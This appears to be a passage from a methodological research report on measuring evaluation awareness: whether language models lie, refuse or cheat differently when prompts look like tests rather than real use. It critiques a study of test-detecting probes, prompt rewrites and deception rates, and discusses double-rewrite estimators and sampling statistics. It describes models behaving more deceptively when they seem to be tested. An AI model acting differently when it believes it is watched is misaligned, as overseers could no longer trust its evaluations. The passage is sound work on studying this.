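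| Group | Correct verdict | What an error suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | Flag | The detector does not carry over to new sources |
| Original real requests | No flag | The same |
| Tests in a new style and layout, still recognisable as tests | Flag | It relies on surface form |
| Tests rewritten to look like real use | No flag | It relies on the topic or source |
| Real requests in a new style and layout, still realistic | No flag | It responds to the rewriter's habits |
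| Real requests rewritten to look like tests | Flag | It relies on the topic or source |

The labels can't come from the rewriter's instructions, because the rewriter may not have followed them. People should label the rewrites without seeing the instructions or the detector's scores, and the researcher should replace any rewrites they disagree on. If the study's claim is about whether the model recognises a test, human labels are only an approximation, since the model may recognise a test from signs that people miss.

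The most informative comparison is between the two rewrites of each test. They share a source and a rewriter, so a difference in score can't be due to either of those. The detector should give the higher score to the version that is still recognisable. Guessing would be right on about 50 of the 100 tests and could reach about 60 by luck, so a result of 58 would not show that the detector works. The recognisable versions should not contain words such as "benchmark" or "test", or the comparison will be too easy.

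Baselines show whether the held-out test is too easy in other ways. A word-count classifier, trained on the same data as the detector, should do little better than chance on these pairs. If it does well, the two versions differ in some obvious way, such as length, that the researcher needs to even out. The researcher should also run the comparison with detectors built from shuffled labels and with several built from different framings. The researcher should check the flags separately at the threshold the study will use, because a rewriter can shift all the scores up or down without changing their order.

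The test set is valid for only one final test. A researcher who uses it to choose a layer, a threshold or a framing has in effect trained on it, and needs new rewrites to measure how well the chosen detector works.

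## Writing edits that change one thing

A detector can pass all of those tests without showing what else a rewrite changed. Those other changes depend on how the rewrite was written and why it was kept. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, by Xiong and colleagues, is a good example because it includes the instructions to the rewriter, several before-and-after examples and the counts behind its averages.

### Seven rewrites per prompt

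Xiong and colleagues used 371 role-play items. Each contains a situation in which someone has a reason to lie and a question for that person, which the model answers in character. Nguyen and colleagues, who built the probe used in the study, had found that it classified 80.59% of the prompts in a role-play dataset as tests.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each item seven times, and the researchers kept the version that the probe scored as closest to real use. Six models then answered the originals and the rewrites. OpenAI's o4-mini compared each response with an honest and a deceptive example and classified it as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

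The mean score rose from 0.056 to 0.073, and the share of items above the threshold for real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. The table shows how the responses changed, as percentages of each model's total.

| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 → 19.7 | 63.2 → 39.7 | 22.2 → 40.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5 → 38.0 | 55.3 → 26.1 | 38.3 → 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.2 → 19.4 | 90.6 → 55.0 | 3.2 → 25.6 |
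| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.7 → 13.5 | 92.4 → 69.7 | 1.9 → 16.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.2 → 14.6 | 78.4 → 75.7 | 8.4 → 9.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7 → 22.4 | 94.3 → 55.1 | 0.0 → 22.4 |

On average, honest responses rose by 12.6 percentage points and refusals by 12.8, while deceptive responses fell by 25.5. An earlier version of the study, *StealthEval*, reported effects about half as large for the same 30% rise in the mean score.

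Xiong and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to deception when they think they are being tested, so existing safety tests may make them look less trustworthy than they are. (Their discussion also calls benchmark scores optimistic upper bounds, but these numbers suggest the opposite.) They support this conclusion with a manual audit, a control and a comparison across models. In the control, they perturbed sentences at random without using the probe, and 15.1% of the results scored above the threshold, about the same as the originals. In the comparison, five of the six models became much less deceptive after the rewrites, even though the probe reads only Llama's activations. But the models would also change together if the rewrites had given all of them a different task.

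### The missed deadline

In one published item, the model plays an employee who has missed an important deadline. The manager is strict, a performance review is coming up, and the text suggests that the employee might offer an excuse. The manager then asks why the project was late. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that software integration problems had caused the delay, and the judge classified the response as deceptive.

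In the rewrite, a user has missed the deadline, is thinking of blaming circumstances and asks what to tell the manager. The same model's response urged the user to take responsibility, and the judge classified it as honest. The probe's score rose from 0.0664 to 0.1207, above the threshold of 0.103.

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Who the model speaks as | The employee | An assistant |
| Whom it addresses | The manager | The employee |
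| What it has to provide | The employee's answer | Advice on what to say |
| Who would hear a lie | A fictional manager | Apparently a real one |
| What counts as honest | The employee admits the mistake | The assistant recommends admitting it |

The rewriter followed its instructions, which were to preserve the core facts and intent but also to turn the question into one the narrator asks in the first person, such as "what should I say when ...?". An auditor checking the rewrites against those instructions would therefore have approved this one. The same instructions applied to all 371 items, so the change of speaker is probably common.

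Another published rewrite also drops some of the original's content. The original is a role-play in which an employee wants to spread false rumours about a co-worker named Emily. In the rewrite, the user asks how to "subtly reinforce negative perceptions" of her work, with no mention that the rumours are false. The rewrite also reads as a request for help against a real colleague, which gives a model a reason to refuse that was absent from the role-play.

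A model could give both responses to the missed deadline without changing its standards. In its published guidelines for Claude, Anthropic applies honesty norms only to sincere assertions, so playing a role or lying at a user's request does not breach them. Anthropic treats helping a user deceive somebody else as a question of avoiding harm. Under these guidelines, Claude may invent an excuse when playing the employee and advise a real employee against inventing one. This doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.1 responded as it did, but a consistent policy could produce the whole shift.

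Some definitions would not count the invented excuse as a lie either. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the answers the model consistently gives as an assistant, but the model has no such answer about why a fictional project was late. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that prompting a model to play a character changes its answers but has little effect on what it represents internally as true. This is suggestive at best, because they relied partly on truth probes, which can fail in role-play. But it gives some reason not to treat an in-character answer as a sign of how honest the model itself is.

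The judge's categories also fit the two tasks differently. Its instructions define a refusal as a response that declines, deflects, or discusses honesty and deception. Claude's advice to the employee discusses honesty at length, so the judge could reasonably have counted it as a refusal. Some of the 12.8-point rise in refusals may therefore be responses that gave advice.

Evaluation awareness may still have had an effect, since the rewrites may well have made the prompts look more real and the models may have responded to that. But every comparison of an original with such a rewrite also compares role-play with advice, so the published results can't separate the two effects.

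### Rewrites that still looked like tests

Only 98 of the 371 rewrites scored above the threshold, and the probe still classified the other 73.6% as tests. Llama gave 146 fewer deceptive responses to the rewrites than to the original prompts. Even if each of those 98 rewrites had eliminated a deceptive response, at least 48 more were eliminated on prompts that the probe still classified as tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 132 fewer deceptive responses and Claude Opus 4.1 gave 108 fewer, so crossing the threshold can't account for the full change in those models either.

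A threshold is only a convention, and a prompt could become more realistic without crossing it. Xiong and colleagues take this view. They describe their effects as lower bounds, reasoning that stronger rewrites would have moved the scores further. This reasoning holds only if evaluation awareness caused the effects. If the change of task caused them, a more realistic prompt with the same task might produce no further change, and the effect of realism could be much smaller than 25.5 points.

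The rise in score is weak evidence that the rewritten prompts are more realistic. The instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed research findings that prompts from real use tend to be shorter and less structured. Nguyen and colleagues had noticed the same patterns in the prompts their probe scored highest and lowest, so the rewriter was imitating features already known to go with the score. They also noticed, more tentatively, that the probe tended to score conversations containing deceptive actions as more test-like than honest ones. A rewrite that softens the deception might then raise the score and make an honest response more likely, without looking any more real.

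### Keeping the highest of seven scores

The researchers used the probe to choose the rewrites and then reported the rise in the probe's score. This inflates the rise, even if the rewrites are no more realistic than the originals. Suppose the seven versions of a prompt differ only in incidental wording, and their scores follow a normal distribution around the original's score with standard deviation σ. The expected value of the highest of n scores lies above the original's by

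σ × ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the density of a standard normal distribution at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The expression n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the density for one of the n draws landing at x and all the others falling below it. The integral is 0 for one draw, 0.85 for three and 1.35 for seven. Choosing the best of seven therefore raises the score by 1.35 standard deviations on average when there is nothing to find.

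Choosing the highest-scoring of seven versions would by itself produce the observed rise of 0.017 if the versions' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.013 (0.017 / 1.35). That spread is plausible, since the published examples rose by 0.054 to 0.088. A study that selects rewrites this way needs to report the spread and the average score of all seven versions.

The random-perturbation control does not correct for this, because the researchers did not choose the best of seven perturbed versions. Selection therefore adds an expected 1.35σ to the rewrites' scores but nothing to the control's. If each version had an independent 15% chance of scoring above the threshold, at least one of seven would do so 68% of the time (1 − 0.85⁷). Versions of the same prompt have similar scores, so the true figure would be much lower, but a rise to 26.4% would not be surprising. Xiong and colleagues infer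 from the control that optimisation, not chance, raised the scores. They are probably right, but optimising a score can raise it without making the prompts more realistic.

Selection also favours off-target changes. Write a version's score as t + u, where t is the part due to realism and u is the part due to everything else, and let the two vary independently between versions with standard deviations σₜ and σᵤ. Choosing the highest of seven scores raises them on average by

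gain in t = 1.35 × σₜ² / √(σₜ² + σᵤ²)

gain in u = 1.35 × σᵤ² / √(σₜ² + σᵤ²)

If σₜ is 1 and σᵤ is 3, the score rises by 4.27. Realism contributes 0.43 of that, and the other 3.84, nine tenths of the gain, comes from features such as length or layout. If the model under study also responds to those features, selection has biased the measured behaviour as well as the score.

### Large edits move both measurements

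Xiong and colleagues also grouped the rewrites by how much the score had risen. In groups with larger rises, a larger share of responses changed from deceptive to honest or to a refusal, most clearly for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. They call this correlational evidence that the score captures something relevant to behaviour.

A difference in the size of the edits would also make larger score rises go with more changes in behaviour. Suppose 100 rewrites only remove labels, and each raises the score by 0.01. Another 100 also change the speaker and the task, and each raises it by 0.05. The model's response changes for 10 rewrites in the first group and 50 in the second. The score may have risen because of the layout, while the behaviour changed because of the task. Comparing rewrites that keep the same task and change a similar share of the words would help to separate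 these explanations.

The groups also overlap, so the seven points on the curve are not independent. A rewrite that raised the score by at least 0.07 is also in the groups for at least 0.06, 0.05 and so on down to 0.01.

The study's summary measure, Awareness Elasticity, divides the weighted changes between honest, deceptive and refusing responses by the change in score. This ratio is meaningful only if the change in score measures how much evaluation awareness changed. An inflated rise in score makes the ratio too small, and a change of task can make it too large.

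### What people achieve with minimal edits

One remedy is to change as little of the text as possible. Researchers have studied such edits as a way to improve training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and negative reviews into positive ones. The workers had to make the new label fit, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. A training set that includes both the original and edited reviews is called counterfactually augmented data.

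The edits showed that a simple classifier based on word frequencies relied on spurious features, and training on the edited reviews reduced that reliance. When trained on 1,707 original reviews, the classifier correctly labeled 80.0% of the originals and 51.0% of the edited versions, which is close to guessing. When trained on both, it correctly labeled 83.7% of the originals and 87.3% of the edited versions. The classifier trained only on originals had treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. The editors had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data each appeared equally often with both labels and no longer predicted either.

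Even careful human edits varied from person to person and could often be detected. Two workers edited each review, and of the positions that at least one of them changed, both changed only 25.5%. This overlap fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. A long prompt therefore probably has many reasonable minimal edits, which may affect a model differently. BERT, an early language model, could also tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

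Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, showed how minimal edits can also make a classifier treat genuine features as spurious. Suppose two features indicate a label, and every editor changes only the first. The second then appears unchanged in both versions, once with each label, so a classifier trained on the pairs learns to ignore it. In their simplified linear model, training on such pairs gave worse results than training on the originals whenever the edited features carried less than about 77% of the genuine signal (measured by the squared distance between the classes).

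They found a similar problem in sentence pairs, where a classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier trained only on edits that inserted words correctly classified 79.3% of new insertions but only 55.0% of edits that added or removed a negation. One trained on the same number of ordinary examples correctly classified 69.3% of the negation edits. Training on more kinds of edit, with the same amount of data, improved accuracy on a different dataset.

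The edits also strengthened some existing shortcuts. Sentences containing "no" or "not" were already more likely to be contradictions, and the edited data made this pattern stronger. On two sets of sentences that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% and from 63.3% to 55.7%.

Minimal edits to prompts can also miss part of the property they target. If an editor always removes the headings but leaves the neat dilemma, a finding of no effect is weak evidence about evaluation awareness. Researchers need to use several kinds of small edit to cover the property and check that none changes the task.

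### Writing and checking the edits

Researchers should list what must stay fixed before anyone rewrites an input. For the missed deadline, the list includes who speaks, to whom, what they are asked for, what the employee did, who could be harmed and what the judge will count as honest. An instruction to preserve the meaning is too vague. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), three annotators judged rewritten test items on five yes-or-no criteria and found that 97.83% preserved the meaning but only 91.67% preserved the answer. Asking separately about the answer revealed problems that a general question about meaning missed.

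People should then compare each rewrite with its original. As with the held-out rewrites, they should not see the detector's scores. They also should not see the model's responses or know which version is the original. They can answer a separate question for each item on the list, and another about whether a real user might write the text. Disagreements can reveal ambiguous edits. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators who checked whether edits had damaged a paper's reasoning disagreed most about edits to conclusions, partly because a word such as "significant" could be a statistical claim or just emphasis. Researchers should revise or drop doubtful rewrites before they measure behaviour, so that the results don't influence which prompts they keep.

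#### Placebo rewrites

Rewriting a prompt can itself affect a model's answers, whatever the purpose of the edit. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tested this by paraphrasing questions that ask a model whether it is under developer oversight. A language model chose the best of three neutral paraphrases for each question. Accuracy fell significantly for 13 of 36 models and rose for others. A separate control measured chance variation by repeating 120 harmless prompts unchanged, which moved the compliance rate by only 0.14 percentage points on average. This control doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing.

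A placebo rewrite changes the wording but is not meant to change the target property. *Compared to What?* (2026) matches the placebo to the real edit in size by asking a language model for a paraphrase that changes about the same fraction of tokens. If the real rewrites lower deception by 25 points and the placebos by 15, general effects of rewriting could explain 15 of the 25 points. Rewriting each rewritten text again is another way to remove such effects.

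The placebos also need to go through the same selection. If the study keeps the highest-scoring of seven real rewrites, it should generate seven placebos per prompt and keep the highest-scoring of those. Selection then benefits both groups in the same way, provided that their scores vary by similar amounts. However, if the detector works at all, selection may make the placebos slightly more realistic, so subtracting their effect could remove some of the real one. Reporting results for an unselected placebo as well shows how much this matters. It is simpler to avoid selection by testing all seven rewrites or one chosen at random.

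A placebo can't correct for changes that only the real instructions produce. A paraphrase of the missed-deadline prompt would still have the model play the employee, so subtracting the paraphrase's effect would leave the change of speaker in the result.

#### One cue at a time

Researchers can separate the effect of appearance from the effect of the task by writing the two missing versions. In one, a user asks the model to help rehearse a difficult conversation by playing an employee who has missed a deadline, and then asks the manager's question. This version looks like real use but keeps the role-play. The other version keeps the labels SCENARIO and QUESTION but asks what the employee should tell the manager. The table gives invented rates of deceptive responses for all four versions.

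| Task | Looks like a test | Looks like real use |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as the employee | 80% | 76% |
| Advise the employee | 30% | 26% |

The assistant-style rewrite (26%) is 54 points below the original (80%). Changing only the appearance lowers the figure by 4 points in either row, and changing only the task lowers it by 50. Different results could just as easily show that appearance matters more. Comparisons within a row are more trustworthy because the judge would need separate criteria for role-play and advice.

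Within one task, researchers can then change the headings, length, wording and neatness of the dilemma separately. They should also test all the changes together, because cues can substitute for one another. Suppose a model behaves as if it is being tested whenever the prompt has either headings or a neat dilemma. If the prompt has both, removing only one has no effect, and researchers who stopped there would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both might change the model's behaviour completely.

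#### A second detector

A detector that wasn't used to write or choose the rewrites gives a fairer estimate of how much they changed the target property. In the example with σₜ = 1 and σᵤ = 3, the first detector's score rose by 4.27. A second detector that measured realism on the same scale but had unrelated errors would show an average rise of 0.43.

The two detectors must not share faults. If both respond to headings, removing the headings will raise both scores. The second should be trained on different data and preferably be of a different kind, such as a judge that compares the two versions, as some studies of agent audits use. If the first detector shows a large change and the second shows almost none, the researchers have probably tuned their edits to the first detector's errors and should write new ones before concluding anything about behaviour.

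## Correcting for unintended changes with a second rewrite

Careful instructions reduce a rewriter's off-target changes but rarely eliminate them. For *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories in March 2026. All three models moved each of the 13 measured style features in the same direction, whether they were told to "improve" the story or just "rewrite" it. Words got longer and vocabulary more varied, and with the "improve" instruction the share of stories containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%. Telling the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller on average.

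Changes this consistent might cancel out if both texts in a comparison have been rewritten, so Reber and colleagues rewrote each rewritten text again. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), measures how much an attribute such as sentiment or length affects the score a reward model gives a response.

### One rewrite or two

Let R(y) be the score of response y, leaving the prompt out of the notation, and let T = 1 if the response has the attribute and T = 0 if it lacks it. The naive estimator uses no rewrites:

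naive = average of R(y) where T = 1 − average of R(y) where T = 0

If the negative responses in the data also have more typos, this difference includes the effect of the typos.

Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite that gives the response the attribute and Re(y, 0) for one that removes it. The single-rewrite estimator averages

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) where T = 1

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) where T = 0

and the double-rewrite estimator averages

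R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) where T = 1

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) where T = 0

RATE uses the double rewrite, as follows:

1. Label each response as having or lacking the attribute.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to the opposite value and change nothing else.
3. Have the model rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
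5. Average the differences over the responses that had the attribute to get the ATT, and over those that lacked it to get the ATU.
6. Weight these two averages by the groups' shares of the data to get the ATE.

The original's score does not appear in the calculation.

Suppose that an attribute truly adds 0.10 to a score, and that any rewrite also tidies the text, which adds 0.30. Rewriting a text that is already tidy adds nothing more for tidiness. An untidy text without the attribute scores 0.

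| Original text | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacked the attribute | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Had the attribute | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

The single rewrite is wrong by 0.30 in both rows, but in opposite directions. If a share p of the texts had the attribute, its average is

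p × (−0.20) + (1 − p) × 0.40 = 0.10 + 0.30 × (1 − 2p)

In a balanced sample, p is 0.5 and the errors cancel, leaving the correct 0.10. If every text has the attribute, the estimate is −0.20, which has the wrong sign. Most studies that make tests look realistic are in the second situation, because they start only from tests. Xiong and colleagues, for example, rewrote all their items in one direction, towards real use.

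The table also shows how much the tidying itself changes the score. An original and its second rewrite have the same value of the attribute, so the 0.30 difference between their scores must come from something else. Reber and colleagues made this comparison on real data and found that the scores shifted, which showed that their rewrites were imperfect.

### When the errors cancel

The theorem behind RATE divides a response's features into three parts: the attribute w, features z that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and features ξ that it may change, such as the grammar. It rests on two assumptions. One is that a rewrite draws its new ξ from the same distribution whether it adds the attribute or removes it. A rewriter that always fixes typos satisfies this, and so does one that fixes them half the time in both directions. The other is that the score is a sum,

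R = g(w, z) + h(ξ)

so that fixing typos adds the same amount to a positive review as to a negative one. (Both parts may also depend on the prompt.)

For a response that had the attribute, let ξ′ be the changeable features after the first rewrite and ξ″ those after the second. The expected difference between the two scores is

[g(1, z) + E h(ξ″)] − [g(0, z) + E h(ξ′)] = g(1, z) − g(0, z)

The h terms cancel because ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution, leaving the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are then unbiased, with a typical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n responses. The theorem also requires that scores be bounded and that responses be drawn independently from a population where some have the attribute and some don't. The researchers present these as sufficient conditions, so the theorem shows that imperfect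 rewrites can give a correct answer but not that they usually will.

If side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite, the double rewrite can do worse than the single one. Suppose the attribute's true effect is 0.10, and tidying adds 0.30 when the rewriter adds the attribute but only 0.20 when the rewriter removes it. The double rewrite then gives 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 for both groups, so balancing the sample doesn't help. A balanced single-rewrite study would give 0.15.

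The first assumption also implies that a second rewrite has the same side effects as a first. If the second rewrite tidied the text a little more and added another 0.05 to the score, the double-rewrite estimate would be 0.15 for texts with the attribute and 0.05 for those without it. Both are still much closer to 0.10 than the single-rewrite estimates are.

Some drift of this kind is likely. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) passed 20 texts through chains of 50 rewrites by older models. Properties such as length and reading difficulty often kept changing after the first rewrite, though less often when the models were told to rephrase the text without altering its meaning than when they were told to take inspiration from it or continue it. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) had models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row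 and found that the wording tended to alternate between two forms. A first and a second rewrite might therefore differ systematically even without steady drift.

Researchers can measure either problem by having the model paraphrase the first rewrite without restoring the attribute. Any average change in score then comes from the extra rewrite.

### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on attributes whose effect they could predict. One was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to its score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change the opening. One review with 30% of its words misspelled scored −7.6. Its first and second rewrites both scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had corrected the typos without being asked. The single rewrite therefore gives an effect of −2.0 for this review, and the double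 rewrite gives 0. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In another test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that scores how positive a text is, and estimated the effect of length, which should also be close to zero. They sampled about 9,000 film reviews in different proportions, ranging from a set in which length and sentiment were unrelated to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed greatly with the sample. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate became slightly more negative as the correlation grew.

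A third test used 5,148 responses that people had rated for helpfulness and complexity. The true effect of helpfulness on the reward model's score was unknown, but it should not depend on how often helpful responses in the sample were also complex. The naive estimate rose as helpfulness and complexity became more correlated. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and those from the double rewrite varied slightly less.

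These tests are good evidence that correlations in the data don't bias RATE's estimates, and that it finds little or no effect where there should be none. They are weaker evidence that it measures the size of real effects correctly, because the only known effects in the tests were zero. The typo test also suits the method unusually well, since GPT-4o fixes typos whichever direction it rewrites in.

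On leading reward models, the naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Much of the apparent preference for long responses may therefore come from other features that long responses tend to have. One of the models was designed partly to reduce another's length bias, and the improvement was smaller by RATE's estimate than by the naive one.

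A large effect does not necessarily mean the reward model is at fault. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to create pairs of responses and showed the pairs to people. Models preferred the version with a list or other visible structure in 89.5% of cases, but reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time for this feature, compared with more than half the time for jargon and vagueness.

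### From scored responses to answered prompts

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to responses that a model scores. This report proposes applying it to prompts that a chat model answers. A researcher would rewrite a test prompt to look like real use, rewrite that version to look like a test again, and compare the model's behaviour on the two rewrites.

In the factory example, omissions rose from 10% to 30%, but 18 of those 20 points came from the rewriter dropping the line about the workers. A second rewriter who sees only the first rewrite can restore the headings but not that line. If the model omits the failure in 28% of summaries of the second rewrite, the double-rewrite estimate is 28 − 30 = −2 points, which is correct. Both rewrites lack the line, so its effect cancels. This works only if resemblance to a test has the same effect with and without the line.

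#### Different side effects in each direction

Making a prompt look real and making it look like a test are likely to have different side effects. A rewriter might shorten the prompt and add typos when making it look real, then lengthen it and correct the grammar when making it look like a test. Unless the researcher counts these features as part of looking like a test, the changes to them violate the first assumption, and their effects remain in the estimate. Comparing the length, spelling and stated reasons in the two sets of rewrites would expose the most obvious imbalances.

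How much a rewrite changes also depends on the starting text. In van Nuenen's study, rewriting greatly reduced contractions in transcripts of speech but hardly changed their number in recollections that were already formal. Similarly, a rewriter has more to tidy in a casual message than in an exam question. The models also removed words such as "because", and a rewriter that does this to a prompt may weaken the user's explanation of why they are asking.

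Rewriting prompts also poses a practical problem, because the model may answer them instead. GPT-4o often answered responses phrased as questions until Reber and colleagues added an instruction not to. This could happen far more often with prompts, since most are questions or requests. The attribute being changed must also make sense for the text. When told to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, GPT-4o asked whether the user wanted them "annoyingly the same size".

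A placebo paraphrase is a simpler control because it doesn't require restoring the test's appearance. *Compared to What?* shows how much such a control can change a conclusion. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed a model's answer in 14.9% of cases, but paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%. The study also reanalysed earlier work on gender and writing style in medical prompts and found a larger effect than paraphrasing in only 5 of 120 tests. These comparisons mostly measure how much answers change, not in which direction, so a null result does not rule out a small but consistent effect.

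#### Refusal rates have a ceiling

A refusal rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so effects near these limits can't simply add up. Suppose a model refuses a realistic, untidy prompt 60% of the time and a test-like version of it 80% of the time, an effect of 20 points. If tidying the realistic version raises its refusal rate to 95%, looking like a test can add at most 5 points. The double rewrite compares two tidy versions, so it would give an effect of 5 points or less, which is correct for tidy prompts but far too small for the originals.

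Many prompts have refusal rates close to 0% or 100%. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and sampled 20 responses to each prompt. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the prompts got the same verdict every time, and 78.5% to 92.5% of all responses were refusals. An unintended change that moves a prompt away from the 100% ceiling could make an effect appear, and one that moves it closer could hide an effect.

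Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), have no upper limit, and effects that don't add as percentages may add on this scale. In the example, going from 60% to 80% multiplies the odds of refusal by 2.67. Multiplying the odds by the same factor raises 95% to 98.1%, so changes of 20 points and 3.1 points can reflect the same effect on the log-odds. But if the model refuses a prompt in every run, the estimated log-odds are infinite, so researchers would need to fit a statistical model to many prompts together.

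When a question has fixed answers, another way around the problem is to use the probabilities the model assigns to those answers. In *Compared to What?*, changing a biography's gender to female lowered a model's log-odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, even though its answer rarely changed. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, and in open-ended responses the probability of the next token does not measure refusal.

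#### A changed task stays changed

A second rewrite also cannot correct the problem when the first one changes the task. If the first rewrite turns a role-play into a request for advice, as happened in the item about the missed deadline, restoring the test's headings produces a test-like request for advice. The comparison then measures how appearance affects the advice, which may differ from how it affects the role-play. If the second rewriter also restores the role-play, the estimate includes the effect of changing the task.

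That effect can be large. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) turned requests for help with misconduct into questions about whether the act was acceptable, and refusals by eight models rose from 52% to 88%. Stating the requester's motivation while keeping the request raised refusals by only 8 points.

Reber and colleagues' published examples include a similar problem. One original response asked the user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. The first rewrite was supposed to change only the sentiment, but it instead explained that Task Rabbit is a service, and so did the second. Comparing the two rewrites therefore shows how sentiment affects the score of an explanation rather than the score of a request for clarification.

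### Limits on the remaining bias

RATE does not indicate how far off its estimate may be when the assumptions fail. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* offers a bound for a different kind of study, which compares existing texts without rewriting them. Such a study adjusts for a condensed representation of everything in the text except the attribute, and the bound limits the bias from whatever the representation leaves out:

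|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ² is the average squared error when predicting the outcome from the attribute and the representation. The comparison weights each text by one over the estimated probability that it has its actual attribute value, and ν² is the average squared weight. C_Y describes how much the omitted features could add to the prediction of the outcome, and C_D describes how much they could add to the weights. The data don't determine C_Y or C_D, so the researcher has to choose them.

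Suppose an adjusted comparison shows that a model refuses test-like prompts 20 points more often than others, with σ = 0.4 and C_Y = C_D = 0.3. If the representation contains no information about which prompts are test-like, every probability is 0.5, every weight is 2, and ν = 2. The bias is then at most 0.4 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072, so the effect lies between 12.8 and 27.2 points. If the representation makes each prompt either 95% or 5% likely to be test-like, ν = √(1/0.95 + 1/0.05) ≈ 4.6. With the other values unchanged, the range widens to between 3.5 and 36.5 points.

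A researcher can find plausible values for C_Y and C_D by leaving out features known to matter and measuring how much worse the predictions become. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* did this with Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial provided a benchmark. The estimate it examined stayed positive even when the assumed omissions were as serious as masking the drug names and body weights. However, the bound accounts only for omitted features, not sampling error, and the confidence intervals of all its estimates included zero.

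*VoirDire* (2026) presents a method for correcting judges that respond to irrelevant features and derives a bound for imperfect rewrites. The rewrites can be imperfect, but their unintended effects must be small relative to the intended ones. A study that uses double rewrites can check this by reporting the difference between the originals and their second rewrites alongside the estimated effect. In the tidying example, the difference is 0.30 and the estimated effect is 0.10, so if the side effects differed by a third between the two directions, the error would be as large as the effect.

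## Measuring behaviour on original and rewritten inputs

Once the rewrites are ready, the researcher measures how often the model refuses, lies or cheats on the original and rewritten versions of each prompt. Responses to the same prompt vary, so one run per version reveals little about a single prompt. It is better to run the model several times on each version, in fresh conversations with the same settings, and then calculate the difference between the two rates for each prompt.

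### Runs, prompts and pairs

Comparing each rewrite with its own original removes the baseline differences between prompts. The precision of the resulting average depends on the numbers of prompts and runs.

Suppose there are n prompts and k runs of each version. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average effect and the true average over all prompts of this kind, is

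SE = √[(τ² + (v₁ + v₀)/k) / n]

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effect from prompt to prompt, and v₁ and v₀ are the average variances of a single run on the originals and the rewrites. A behaviour with probability p has variance p(1 − p) on one run. Extra prompts shrink both terms, but extra runs shrink only the second. The table uses τ = 0.2 and v₁ = v₀ = 0.2.

| Prompts | Runs per version | Total runs | Standard error |
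|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.0 points |

Running 500 prompts once each is as precise as running 50 prompts a hundred times each, and takes a tenth as many runs. The unit of sampling is the prompt, so a researcher who treated the 5,000 runs of each version in the second row as independent would calculate too small a standard error, about 1 point, and could easily mistake chance for an effect. Researchers can instead calculate one difference per prompt and divide the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of prompts, which accounts for both kinds of variation. If several prompts are variants of one scenario, the unit of sampling is the scenario.

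### Judging the behaviour

A judge usually decides whether a response counts as a refusal, a lie or a cheat, and its mistakes can create an effect. If the behaviour truly occurs at a rate r, and the judge catches a share c of the cases and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

reported rate = c × r + f × (1 − r)

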